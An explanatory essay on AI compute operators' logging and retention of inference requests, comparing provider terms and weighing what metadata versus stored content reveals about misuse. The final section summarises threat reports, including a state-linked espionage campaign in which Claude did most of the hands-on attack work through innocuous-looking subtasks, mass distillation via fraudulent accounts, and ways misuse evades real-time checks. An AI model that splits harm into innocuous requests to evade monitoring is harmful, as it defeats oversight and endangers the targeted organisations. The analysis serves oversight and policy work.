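# Should compute operators keep the content of AI requests or only usage metadata?

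## What an AI request leaves behind and who can see it

Most people who use a large AI model send their questions over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs on specialised chips and sends back an answer. The *compute operator* is the company that runs the data centre or the cloud service, whether or not it made the model. An *inference request* is one call to the model, including both the input sent and the output returned.

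A compute operator can keep the *content* of each request, which is the prompt, any attached files, the results of tools that the model used, and the output. Or it can keep only *usage metadata*, which covers when the request came, the account and network address it came from, the model it went to, and its length and cost. Content can show that somebody asked for help with malware, which a word count would not, but it can also show that somebody asked about a tumour or an unannounced merger. Legislators faced much the same choice over telephone and internet records in the 2000s. AI companies are now making it by contract, and at least one has changed its terms within months.

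### From the application to the chip and back

In an invented example, a claims handler at an insurance company opens a web application, attaches a file called letter_oncology_dubois.pdf and asks for a summary of the diagnosis. The application maker is a small software firm. Its server adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the handler never sees) and a list of tools the model may call, such as a search of the policy database, then sends everything on. The application maker can read both the full request and the response. Apart from the insurer, it is usually the only party that knows which handler made the request.

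Encryption protects the request on the public internet, but someone has to decrypt it at the other end, and that is not always the AI company. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a company that carries web traffic for others, to decrypt requests sent to its US and EU regional addresses. So Cloudflare, which the handler has probably never thought about, briefly holds the letter in readable form.

The package then reaches a managed inference platform. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs one called Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several developers through one interface. The platform checks the customer's credentials, splits the text into tokens (fragments of roughly four characters in English), and passes them to the accelerators, the chips that run the model. The model produces the reply one token at a time. A classifier, a smaller program that looks for forbidden uses, may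 scan the request and the reply. The reply returns along the same route, and a meter records the number of tokens for billing.

A platform's machines have to process the text of a request for the model to answer it, but how much of that text the platform's staff can access depends partly on design. AWS says Mantle, its inference engine for Bedrock, gives its operators no technical means of accessing customer data. AWS calls this "zero operator access", and it has exceptions that depend on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the company stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and its staff may read what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, it stores only the flagged traffic.

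How much of a request the model developer sees depends on where the model runs. A developer that serves its own model is also the platform, so it handles everything. A developer whose model runs on someone else's platform may receive nothing, and the terms can change quickly. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that Bedrock customers could use the new model only if they let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, for 30 days' storage with human review. With every earlier model on Bedrock, that data had stayed inside AWS. By November, AWS's *Data retention* guide listed the sharing option as a leftover with no effect. AWS now did the human review, and Anthropic did not get the content.

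Behind the platform there is often a firm that rents out accelerators. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list*, dated July 2026, names Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS and Cerebras as suppliers of cloud infrastructure. Such a supplier may own the machine without having a login to it. Equinix, in its *Data Privacy Positioning Statement* for a server rental service, told customers that it had no logical access to their data. This is the company's own account, and it covers only logins. An owner with physical access could in principle tamper with the hardware. Confidential computing, in which chips shield data even from the machine's owner, aims to counter that threat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the information a supplier has in the ordinary course of business: chip-hours, types of accelerator, how the chips are networked, power draw and bandwidth. None of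 this includes the text of the oncologist's letter. It may not even distinguish one request from the next, since the supplier sees a tenant keeping thousands of chips busy.

The last party is the data-centre landlord, who supplies the building, power and cooling. Equinix's *Privacy Statement* says the company does not access or process the data on equipment that customers own or control and keep in its data centres. A landlord in this position has access to the electricity meter, the network cables and the visitor records.

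The content can also go to companies outside this route. OpenAI's list includes Snowflake, a data warehouse company, and two outsourcing firms, TaskUs and Accenture, that help moderate content flagged by OpenAI's systems. A company's name doesn't reliably show what it can read. AWS runs the whole platform when a customer calls Claude through Bedrock, but it is one of six infrastructure suppliers when the same customer calls OpenAI directly.

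### A sample log record

Bedrock can write a log entry for each request. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* explains that this logging is off until the customer turns it on, and that the entries go to the customer's own storage. Bedrock fills in all but one of the fields itself, so the platform has this information while it answers, even if it keeps none of it. An entry for the claims request might look like the one below, which uses invented values and a simplified version of AWS's layout. The last three fields are additions of a kind that other services record.

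```
{
  "timestamp":        "2026-11-12T09:14:07Z",
  "requestId":        "7f3c-88e1",
  "region":           "eu-west-1",
  "accountId":        "404155550123",
  "identity":         "role/ClaimsApp/m.okafor",
  "modelId":          "example-model-2",
  "requestMetadata":  { "team": "injury", "case": "dubois-appeal" },
  "inputBody":        "(system prompt, tool list, letter, question)",
  "inputTokenCount":  3620,
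  "outputBody":       "(summary of the diagnosis)",
  "outputTokenCount": 380,
  "cacheReadTokens":  2900,
  "sourceAddress":    "203.0.113.24",
  "classifier":       { "label": "medical", "severity": "low" }
}
```

Most of these fields fall into one of four kinds.

| Kind of record | What it is | Fields in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What the user and the application sent, and what the model returned | inputBody, outputBody |
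| Derived signal | A label or score computed from content, which can outlive it | classifier |
| Usage metadata | Facts about the request other than its content | timestamp, requestId, region, modelId, the token counts, sourceAddress |
| Account data | Who the customer is | accountId, identity |

Anyone who has both the account number and the billing system's records can use them to find the customer's name, payment details and contact details. The identity field may reveal more than many customers expect, because AWS automatically records the role and the session or user name, which here is an employee's name.

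The requestMetadata field does not belong to any single row. It is the only field the caller supplies, and it is meant for sorting costs by team or project. In the sample, someone at the software firm has used it to record a patient's surname and mention an appeal. An operator that promised to keep "only metadata" could keep that entry in good faith.

### Fields that resist sorting

A rough test for a field that is hard to classify is whether it would change if the text were replaced with a different text of the same length, sent from the same account at the same moment. The token counts, time and address would stay the same. The classifier's label may well change, because the software computes it from what the text means. Keeping a field that changes with the meaning keeps some of that meaning, whatever the field is called in the log.

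File names fail this test. In the example, the attachment's name reveals a medical specialty and a patient even if nobody opens the file. Folder names fail it too, yet some software treats them as metadata. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can export usage records to the systems of the organisation that uses it. According to Anthropic's documentation, these records omit the text of a prompt by default but include its length, and events can include the paths of folders a user selected in the desktop application.

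Tool names are harder, because some, like "read file", reveal little about the work, while others, like "scan_open_ports" or "search_patient_records", reveal a good deal. Anthropic prints the names of built-in components and masks many of the names that users invent. By default, its records replace a user's own name for an agent (a helper program with a set task) with "custom", but print a user's own name for a skill (a packaged set of instructions) in full.

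System prompts are content, since they are part of the input. But the application maker writes them, they are often identical across millions of requests, and any secrets in them are more likely to be commercial than personal. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for logging calls to AI models, makes recording both messages and system instructions opt-in. It warns that messages are "likely" to contain sensitive information and that system instructions "may". It also recommends recording stop sequences by default. The caller chooses these strings to mark where the model should stop writing, so the technical settings can include a few words of the customer's own text.

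OpenAI's terms classify the *structured output schema*, a template listing the fields the model should fill in, as system data that contains no customer content. The company may therefore store the schema outside the region a customer has chosen for its data. But a schema with fields named "hiv_status" and "date_of_arrest" reveals what the application is for, though nothing about any one person.

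When many requests begin with the same text, a provider can save the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them. This leaves behind both a count of the tokens read from the cache and the cache itself. The count is close to pure metadata, and OpenTelemetry recommends recording it. It reveals only that the request began like an earlier one, but that can be a clue that both came from the same script. The model computed the cache from every word of the cached passage, though the cache is not itself text. OpenAI may hold it in encrypted form on the machines with the chips for up to 24 hours.

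OpenAI accurately describes classifier scores as metadata derived from customer content, which shows why sorting data into only content and metadata is too coarse. A label such as "Possible malware, severity high" is a few bytes long but may be the most consequential line in the record. Anthropic appears to treat such labels with some care. When its model refuses a request, the exported Claude Code record shows by default whether the refusal had a category, but includes the category itself, such as "cyber" or "bio", only if an administrator turns on extra detail.

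### Processing, storing and reading

A user who complains that "the company sees my prompts" could mean any of three things. The company's machines must *process* a prompt in memory to answer it. The company may also *store* the prompt, keeping it on disk after the request ends. And an employee or contractor may *read* it.

AWS and OpenAI both treat storage and human review as separate options. On Bedrock, a customer can choose a setting under which AWS writes no request or response to durable storage, one that follows each model's own storage policy, or one that permits human review. AWS also supplies a sample rule for organisations that accept storage for abuse detection but not human review, though they then can't use models that require human review. Under one OpenAI arrangement, software scans requests for abuse, but the company still observes *zero data retention* (ZDR), meaning that,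 with stated exceptions, it does not store prompts and outputs once it has answered. Under another, it stores content in encrypted logs that human reviewers may not open unless the law requires it. Under a third, it can store content that its classifiers flag, and people can read that content.

The three acts can also follow one another within a single request. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material. If the classifier finds a possible match, the company keeps the image for a person to check, even for zero data retention (ZDR) customers.

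Even careful documentation can leave it unclear when stored requests may be read. AWS's abuse-detection page limits human review of Claude Fable traffic to what a classifier has flagged, but its data-retention guide allows AWS to review any request to those models. The difference matters a great deal to a hospital or a law firm, and a customer would need to settle it in the contract.

Processing, storing and reading a prompt create different risks. If the operator processes a prompt in January and never stores it, someone who breaks into its systems in March cannot steal it, and a court cannot order the operator to hand it over. Either can happen to a stored prompt. Having a person read the prompt adds another risk even if nothing leaks, because the reader may know Dubois.

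### How much disk space it takes

Request content is probably not too bulky to keep, so storage size is unlikely to be why operators prefer metadata. Suppose, using round numbers rather than any company's figures, that a platform answers 50 million requests a day, each with 4,000 tokens of input and output combined, at 4 bytes a token, and that a metadata record takes 300 bytes. The content would take up 800 gigabytes a day and the metadata 15 gigabytes.

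| | Per request | Per day | Over 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 16,000 bytes | 800 GB | 24 TB |
| Usage metadata | 300 bytes | 15 GB | 450 GB |

Content takes up about 53 times as much space as metadata, but a month of content, at 24 TB, fits on a single large hard disk. Real systems would need more space, since operators keep backup copies and users send images as well as text. Software agents would need even more because they may resend a long history at every step. At 100,000 tokens a request, the monthly total would be 600 TB. That would fill about 25 such disks, which cost very little compared with the accelerators that process 50 million requests a day.

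So the cost of storage is a weak reason for an operator not to keep content. The serious burdens are guarding the archive, controlling who may open it and responding to demands for parts of it.

### Why a licence might carry a duty to keep records

Governments often attach duties to a permission that a business needs, and banks are the usual example. The same approach suits large AI facilities because they are hard to hide and expensive to move, and only a few companies can build them.

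The idea of the compute operator as a "record keeper" for regulators goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). The paper starts from the problem that governments mostly know only what developers choose to report about advanced AI. A cloud company stands between governments and developers, typically serves several AI firms, and already collects usage records for billing. The paper proposes that it also secure its infrastructure, verify certain facts about its customers and cut off those who break the rules. It cites airlines, banks and telephone companies as precedents.

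According to Heim and colleagues, records help governments see where AI development is heading and link heavy computing use to an identifiable customer. They also let investigators work out afterwards what happened and who was responsible. This last purpose is the main reason for a legal duty to keep records. A developer that is breaking the law has good reason not to document it well, so the law has to put the duty on someone else. When discussing security rules, Heim and colleagues mentioned chartering, registration and licences for specialised chips as means of enforcement. A duty to keep records could be enforced the same way, so that an operator that failed to keep them would risk losing its permission to operate.

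They favoured high-level usage data that regulators could request. More detailed records would stay confidential unless an enforcement action or a court case required them. They wrote that it was not currently possible to check a customer's code or data without observing it directly, though they thought confidential computing might change that. They also treated the duty to keep records as separate from any duty to report them.

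The paper is less useful for inference requests than its influence might suggest. Heim and colleagues focused on a few companies running enormous workloads, and they excluded services that offer ready-made models from their definition of a compute provider. They also expected privacy law to be less of a constraint, because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, protects people and the data they had in mind described companies. Neither point applies to the letter about Dubois, which passes through the kind of service they excluded and is about a person's health. Their argument supports a duty to keep usage metadata at large facilities, but it leaves open whether anyone should have to keep prompts.

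Heim and colleagues based their case study on Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that was to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report certain large training runs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The practical half of the proposal has held up better than its legal basis, since Ansari rates providers' metadata and billing records as a form of monitoring that can be deployed today. The main gap is coverage, because each provider has records only of its own customers and nobody has them for machines that companies run on their own premises.

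A facility licence also naturally binds whoever runs the building, which may be a landlord that records electricity use and visitors but has no access to prompts. If the landlord had to keep prompts, it would first have to gain access to data that it now assures its tenants it never touches.

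## What "retention" and "zero retention" mean in current services

Companies that answer AI requests have prompts they could keep, unlike data-centre landlords, and for now what they store depends largely on their own terms. A company that "retains data for 30 days" may store every prompt or only suspicious ones, and the 30 days may be a maximum or a minimum. The terms below date from November or early December 2026 unless otherwise noted.

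### OpenAI's default and its exceptions

OpenAI sells access to its models through an API, which other companies' software uses to send requests. As of 23 November, OpenAI creates abuse-monitoring logs for this traffic by default. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if it reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

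OpenAI also stores content that some features need in order to work, which it calls *application state*. It keeps a saved conversation or an uploaded file until the customer deletes it. By default, it keeps responses from its Responses API, one of the main ways customers call its models, for at least 30 days so that the customer can fetch them again.

A customer that objects only to the abuse logs can apply for *Modified Abuse Monitoring*, which keeps content out of those logs but doesn't affect application state. Under ZDR, OpenAI keeps content out of the logs and also ignores any instruction to save a response for later. ZDR doesn't cover files uploaded for repeated use or batches of requests sent for later processing, so that content is still stored on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI has to approve each customer for either control, and approved customers become responsible for making sure their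 own users follow OpenAI's policies.

OpenAI can also make particular models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after telling them in writing. Under what it calls *Safety Retention*, it may then store whatever its classifiers flag in those customers' traffic to those models, and its staff may read it. OpenAI limits this to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", a phrase that leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. Unflagged traffic is handled as before.

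OpenAI keeps images of suspected child sexual abuse even under ZDR. It explained in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) that the law requires it to report them. The exception appears in a footnote to the promise that OpenAI staff can't review customer content.

Another category, which OpenAI calls *system data*, consists of account details, profiles of the people who use the service directly, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. OpenAI defines it as data without customer content, so a promise about content doesn't cover it, and neither does the 30-day limit on abuse logs. For the claims handler at the insurance company, ZDR would cover the oncologist's letter but not the record that the software firm's account sent 3,620 tokens at 09:14.

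### Storing on suspicion and storing everything

Google Cloud divides the models it sells into three groups with different logging rules. For most of Google's own models, it logs prompts only when a classifier detects activity suspicious enough to investigate. It keeps those prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. Customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, instead of accepting the online terms, are exempt by default. Google might therefore log a suspicious prompt from a small software firm that accepted the online terms, but not the same prompt sent to the same model by a large insurer that signed a Master Agreement.

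The strictest rules apply to other companies' models that Google designates as "Advanced AI". These include Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google logs every prompt and response for these models and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. Customers can't encrypt the logs with their own keys, and they need the model developer's approval for an exemption.

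A category called "Google Frontier Models" falls between these groups. So far it contains one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser limits on cybersecurity work. Google may log all prompts and responses to it for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own cloud environment. If the customer has a master agreement, Google has no right to human review, and on that basis it describes the logs as meeting zero data retention (ZDR) standards. This is a much looser use of the term than OpenAI's, which refers to prompts that OpenAI doesn't store.

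AWS also sets retention by model. When it stores Claude Fable or OpenAI traffic, it keeps that traffic for up to 30 days. For most other models on Bedrock, such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores nothing for review, even if the customer's settings would permit it. If a customer has set its account to zero retention, AWS refuses any request to a model that requires storage. This is a useful safeguard because an employee who picks the wrong model gets an error message instead of leaving a copy of the letter behind.

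Microsoft sells OpenAI's models and others through a platform called Foundry. Under terms from May 2026, Microsoft looks for signs of recurring abuse and, if it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and outputs for review. Software reviews the sample first, without storing anything. If a person needs to review it, Microsoft stores the text in a separate database, and each employee needs a manager's approval for temporary access. Approved customers can opt out of the storage and human review, and can confirm this by checking that a setting called ContentLogging is off. Automated review may still continue for these customers.

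Those terms don't give a number of days. A customer, Simon (2025), asked on Microsoft's help forum whether a 30-day limit that no longer appeared in the documentation still applied. A Microsoft moderator replied in February 2025 that it did. A forum answer nearly two years old is weak support for a figure that a hospital might have to put in its own privacy notice.

Companies that host open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, may promise more. Cloudflare's Workers AI offers models trained by others. According to Cloudflare's *Data usage*, the company doesn't keep the inputs or outputs of standard requests after delivering the answer, unless a feature needs storage or the law requires it. Customers don't have to apply for this. But open models don't guarantee such terms. Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, asks customers for a legitimate reason before granting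 ZDR and may refuse, according to its *Zero data retention*.

### The usage metadata that providers keep

Cloudflare is unusually specific about the metadata it may keep: account and model identifiers, timestamps, request and response sizes, token counts, latency, the source of the request and error codes. It may use this metadata to run, secure, support and bill for the service. The same page gives no retention period for it.

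At Amazon, a customer can see part of this record in CloudTrail, the log of account activity that AWS switches on when the customer opens an account. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* says that the log records ordinary calls to Bedrock's older endpoint (the address that software calls) by default. An entry gives the caller's identity, the time, the network address, the calling software and the model, but not the prompt. For answers that arrive piece by piece, a further entry, also without the prompt, adds the token counts, which in AWS's example are 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens.

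Customers can pay for more detailed CloudTrail events, some of which contain derived signals. One of AWS's examples records that a filter blocked an input for violence with high confidence and also found an email address.

By default, CloudTrail doesn't log model calls made through AWS's newer Mantle endpoint. It does so only if the customer turns this logging on and pays for it, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*. Once logging is on, CloudTrail copies any labels attached to the request word for word, which would include "dubois-appeal" from the sample record. AWS says Bedrock's optional logging of full prompts doesn't work on Mantle. A customer that uses only Mantle and never changes its settings may therefore have no CloudTrail or prompt log of its own calls, even though AWS has to count the tokens to send a bill.

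*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) is the broadest comparison of these practices, covering Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS using documents saved on 22 May. All four count tokens for each request and link requests to an authenticated account. Ansari rates both practices as deployable today, meaning that the technology is in commercial use, and assesses separately whether it would withstand attempts to evade it. Ansari's definition of account tracing includes access for regulators or auditors, but the evidence cited shows little about that access because it consists mostly of security certificates, published retention terms and logs that customers can consult. The survey lists a 60-day window for Google's Advanced AI models, but by 23 November Google's figure was 30 days.

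### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Before June 2026, Anthropic's terms for businesses looked much like OpenAI's. According to its undated help page *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic deletes API prompts and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for features that store data for longer, separate agreements, enforcement of its usage policy and legal duties. As of 4 December, Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company does not retain conversation content by default. These statements could both be true if Anthropic usually deletes content well before the limit, but a lawyer relying on only one of them could easily misunderstand how long Anthropic keeps content.

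Approved customers could get ZDR, and many in regulated industries relied on it. Then, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, which is open only to approved partners. To use either model, customers had to let Anthropic or their cloud provider store every prompt and output for 30 days. Anthropic said it required this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. It calls the models under this rule *Covered Models*, and added Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The rule applies on every platform that sells them.

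Anthropic left existing zero-retention agreements in place for older models and refused requests to the new ones from any customer that hadn't turned storage on. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* instead described the rule as overriding those agreements. A ZDR customer that buys directly from Anthropic can turn storage on for a single workspace, a subdivision of its account. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, the change affects only later requests, and the customer's other workspaces keep ZDR. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

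The stated storage period differs between documents. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days, after which Anthropic deletes the data unless it has opened a safety investigation or has a legal duty to keep it. AWS and Google store traffic to the same models for *up to* 30 days. All three may well keep most requests for about a month, but a customer that has promised its own clients deletion by day 30 needs a maximum, which "at least 30 days" doesn't provide.

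Anthropic says that none of its employees can read the stored conversations by default. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a small group of approved reviewers who can open them only through a controlled route, "for example" when Anthropic's systems flag something. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter or suppress. These controls are sensible, although "for example" leaves room for other reasons to look. Eligible customers can also get audit logs of access and use their own encryption keys, but other customers have to trust Anthropic's description.

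Where the data is stored depends on where the customer buys the model. Anthropic holds the data for direct customers. It says that data from customers who buy through Bedrock or Google Cloud's own platform stays inside AWS or Google Cloud. In June, however, the Bedrock arrangement sent prompts to Anthropic, and on 23 November Google still told customers on its page that they must share Fable 5 and Mythos 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Google's statement may be out of date, or it could mean that Anthropic's software analyses data that Google stores, since Google writes that model developers run automated tools on these logs. For the Fable 5 preview in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, Microsoft tells customers that the model's provider controls the stored data.

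### How customers reacted

Some objections were about neutrality, notice and legal obligations more than safety. Chris Farris, writing for the security research firm Securosis, argued that Bedrock had been worth paying for because AWS stood between its customers and the model developers, and that this neutrality was now gone. He also worried that US authorities could demand European companies' stored prompts from Anthropic. InfoQ reported that the new data-sharing setting went live at the same minute as the models, with no advance notice to security teams. US health organisations need a special contract with any company that handles patient data, and one Reddit user asked whether Anthropic would sign one with Bedrock customers. A German practitioner called the rule a deal breaker.

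Microsoft sells Anthropic's models, but it limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* (10 June), which cited a Reuters report based on The Verge. On 12 June AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw both models from all users. The reason was a US export-control directive, not the complaints about storage. By November Anthropic again listed Fable 5 as generally available.

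Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in an August risk report, expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Anthropic saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt the same rule. But a week after the risk report, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering ZDR for its most advanced models, supported by a new system for detecting misuse called Private Safety Processing.

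At the start of September, Anthropic changed its policy, at least for some customers, by announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud storage. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company had worked with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks, and that many had found models with data retention difficult to use.

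CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstated the change. The 30-day rule still applies to all customers that don't have an exemption. Anthropic offers the temporary ZDR exemption only for a customer's own internal business applications and can withdraw it. As of 4 November, AWS planned to end the exemption on Bedrock on 31 December 2026 and then store all traffic for up to 30 days again. Under the permanent replacement, as The Stack pointed out, customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, though they choose where to keep it.

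### What zero retention leaves in place

The table sets out the main terms, with the date of each. "Window" refers to content only.

| Service | Content kept | Metadata kept | Window | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default (23 Nov 2026) | Prompts and responses | Classifier results, usage, account and billing data | Up to 30 days | Longer for legal duties or to prevent harm; saved files until deleted |
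| OpenAI API, ZDR (23 Nov 2026) | None from covered features | Usage, account and billing data | None | Images flagged as possible child abuse; Safety Retention |
| Anthropic API, default (undated) | Prompts and outputs | Token counts, account identity, classifier results | Up to 30 days | Policy enforcement; legal duties; features with longer storage |
| Anthropic API, ZDR (4 Dec 2026) | None from covered features | Classifier results | None | Flagged content for up to 2 years; legal duties |
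| Anthropic Covered Models (Nov 2026) | All prompts and outputs | As for the API default | At least 30 days | Safety investigations; legal duties; temporary ZDR |
| Google Cloud, most Google models (23 Nov 2026) | Prompts logged on suspicion | Account activity logs | Up to 90 days | Master-agreement customers exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, Advanced AI (23 Nov 2026) | All prompts and responses | Account activity logs | Up to 30 days | ZDR if the developer approves |
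| AWS Bedrock (Nov 2026) | None, flagged or all, depending on the model | Caller, time, address and model in CloudTrail (older endpoint) | Up to 30 days | Suspected child abuse images; ZDR for eligible customers |
| Microsoft Foundry (May 2026) | Samples of suspicious traffic | Request and resource identifiers | No figure | Approved customers can opt out of storage |
| Cloudflare Workers AI (Nov 2026) | None for standard requests | Account, model, times, sizes, token counts, source, errors | None | Features that need storage; legal duties |

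Under Anthropic's definition of ZDR, which is the most exact, Anthropic does not store prompts or responses *at rest* after it has returned the answer. The definition does not cover what its software does while the text is in memory. Anthropic's real-time classifiers check ZDR traffic like any other, and as of 2 November Anthropic kept the results to enforce its usage policy. Microsoft can limit a customer's access based on automated review, even if it has stored none of the text. It may then ask the customer to accept human review to avoid further limits.

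Anthropic and OpenAI also differ over what counts as storage, and neither is obviously wrong. Anthropic's ZDR excludes a feature that holds a conversation in encrypted memory for up to an hour after its last use and never writes it to disk. OpenAI, by contrast, lets ZDR customers use its 24-hour encrypted cache.

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic may keep the prompts and outputs of a session that its systems flag for up to two years. A wrongly flagged question about a toxic drug dose could therefore be kept about 23 months longer than an unflagged prompt on the 30-day plan. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep data where the law requires it, so a valid order could make it start storing a ZDR customer's future requests.

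Customers can also use features that ZDR doesn't cover without noticing. Anthropic stores batch jobs for 29 days and files from its code-running tool for up to 30 days, and it warns ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block such features. If the model calls an outside tool, that tool's provider handles the data it receives under its own terms. In the claims example, Anthropic could discard the oncologist's letter within seconds while an outside translation service kept a copy for years.

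## What metadata and content each reveal about misuse

Anthropic's 30-day rule rests on the argument that some attacks become visible only when software can compare many requests. But operators can find some other misuse without stored content. Somebody who opens hundreds of accounts with one stolen credit card leaves evidence in the billing system before sending a prompt. If somebody asks outright for malware, a *real-time check*, a classifier that reads each request while the platform processes it, can block the request without storing it.

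The claim comes closer to the truth for some kinds of misuse than for others.

| Kind of misuse | Usage metadata and account data | Real-time check | Stored content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake accounts | Often enough to find the accounts | Catches open requests for scam material | Often needed to tell a scam from ordinary business |
| Stolen credentials | The natural first signal | Catches openly harmful use of the key | Shows what the thief did |
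| Mass copying of a model's outputs | The main signal | Recognises some extraction prompts | Useful but rarely essential |
| A single openly harmful request | Little use | Enough to block it | Needed only for follow-up |
| Harm spread over many innocuous requests | Can point to odd accounts | Misses much of it | Often needed |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | Weak | Can stop a harmful action | Needed to find the cause |

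Most of the evidence comes from threat reports in which Anthropic and OpenAI describe accounts they have banned. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it publishes its most notable cases, not typical ones. A published case can show that a signal worked once, but not how often it works or what the company missed.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored used Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the attacks succeeded. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, in technical tasks that each looked legitimate on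 their own.

Harm is harder to see when it is split among many requests, and the group launched its campaign before Anthropic noticed. Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but it doesn't say whether it measured this from request counts, the text or both.

An operator with only metadata could have seen some signs of the misuse. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, several a second, which is faster than any person could type. The amount of data going in also differed greatly from the amount of text coming out. Anthropic took this difference as further confirmation that the model was analysing stolen information instead of explaining things to a human reader.

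But the insurance software from the earlier example might look much the same. It sends long letters, gets back short summaries and could do so thousands of times an hour. Metadata could have put the attackers on a list of heavy automated users, but someone would then have had to read the content to distinguish them from the insurer. Anthropic also needed the content to respond. Over the next ten days it mapped the operation and notified affected organisations, which it could not have identified from token counts.

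Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases in which any single request reveals even less. In one, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to source goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic calls this activity particularly challenging to identify because procurement departments routinely produce requests for quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. The manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described getting around European trade controls. A real-time check might have caught one of those briefings, but it would not have linked the briefing to earlier orders without a record of them.

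### Copied outputs, fake accounts and stolen keys

Metadata works much better against *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. Developers do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of covertly distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

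Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a developer through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases through other companies that had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic with coordinated timing. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of the accounts to individual researchers. It doesn't define "request metadata," which could include caller-supplied fields like the free-text label in the sample log.

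Content also helped reveal the misuse. Anthropic gives a sample prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The request is normal on its own, but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Software has to compare the text to recognise the variations, but it could compute a short fingerprint of each prompt, keep that and discard the prompt. Anthropic says it has built "behavioral fingerprinting systems", without explaining what goes into a fingerprint.

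The copying has since grown. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three developers. Anthropic now uses metadata to find accounts that belong to reseller networks and tries to attribute them to an organisation, instead of banning them one at a time. The company also runs classifiers to detect extraction attempts. Google and OpenAI have reported similar attacks on their models.

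Account data can also point to ordinary criminals. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of accounts used for phishing, at least one account was reportedly registered with an address that also sent phishing messages. Anyone comparing registration addresses with the addresses that sent phishing messages could have found the match without reading a prompt.

Fraud against the public is harder to recognise from such records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam against Indonesian men that very likely operated from Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between supervisors and workers, and to write daily reports estimating how much money they would eventually take from each victim. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. OpenAI says the scammers' inputs were its main evidence of the scam's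 impact, but it doesn't say what first drew its attention. In a metadata log, these accounts might have looked like those of a busy office whose staff spoke different languages.

In a similar case from Kenya, Anthropic banned a user who had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets, made to look like spontaneous public support for a government minister. The user ran the same template for shops and other retail brands, so an operator with only records of time, volume and cost could hardly have told the political tweets from the advertising.

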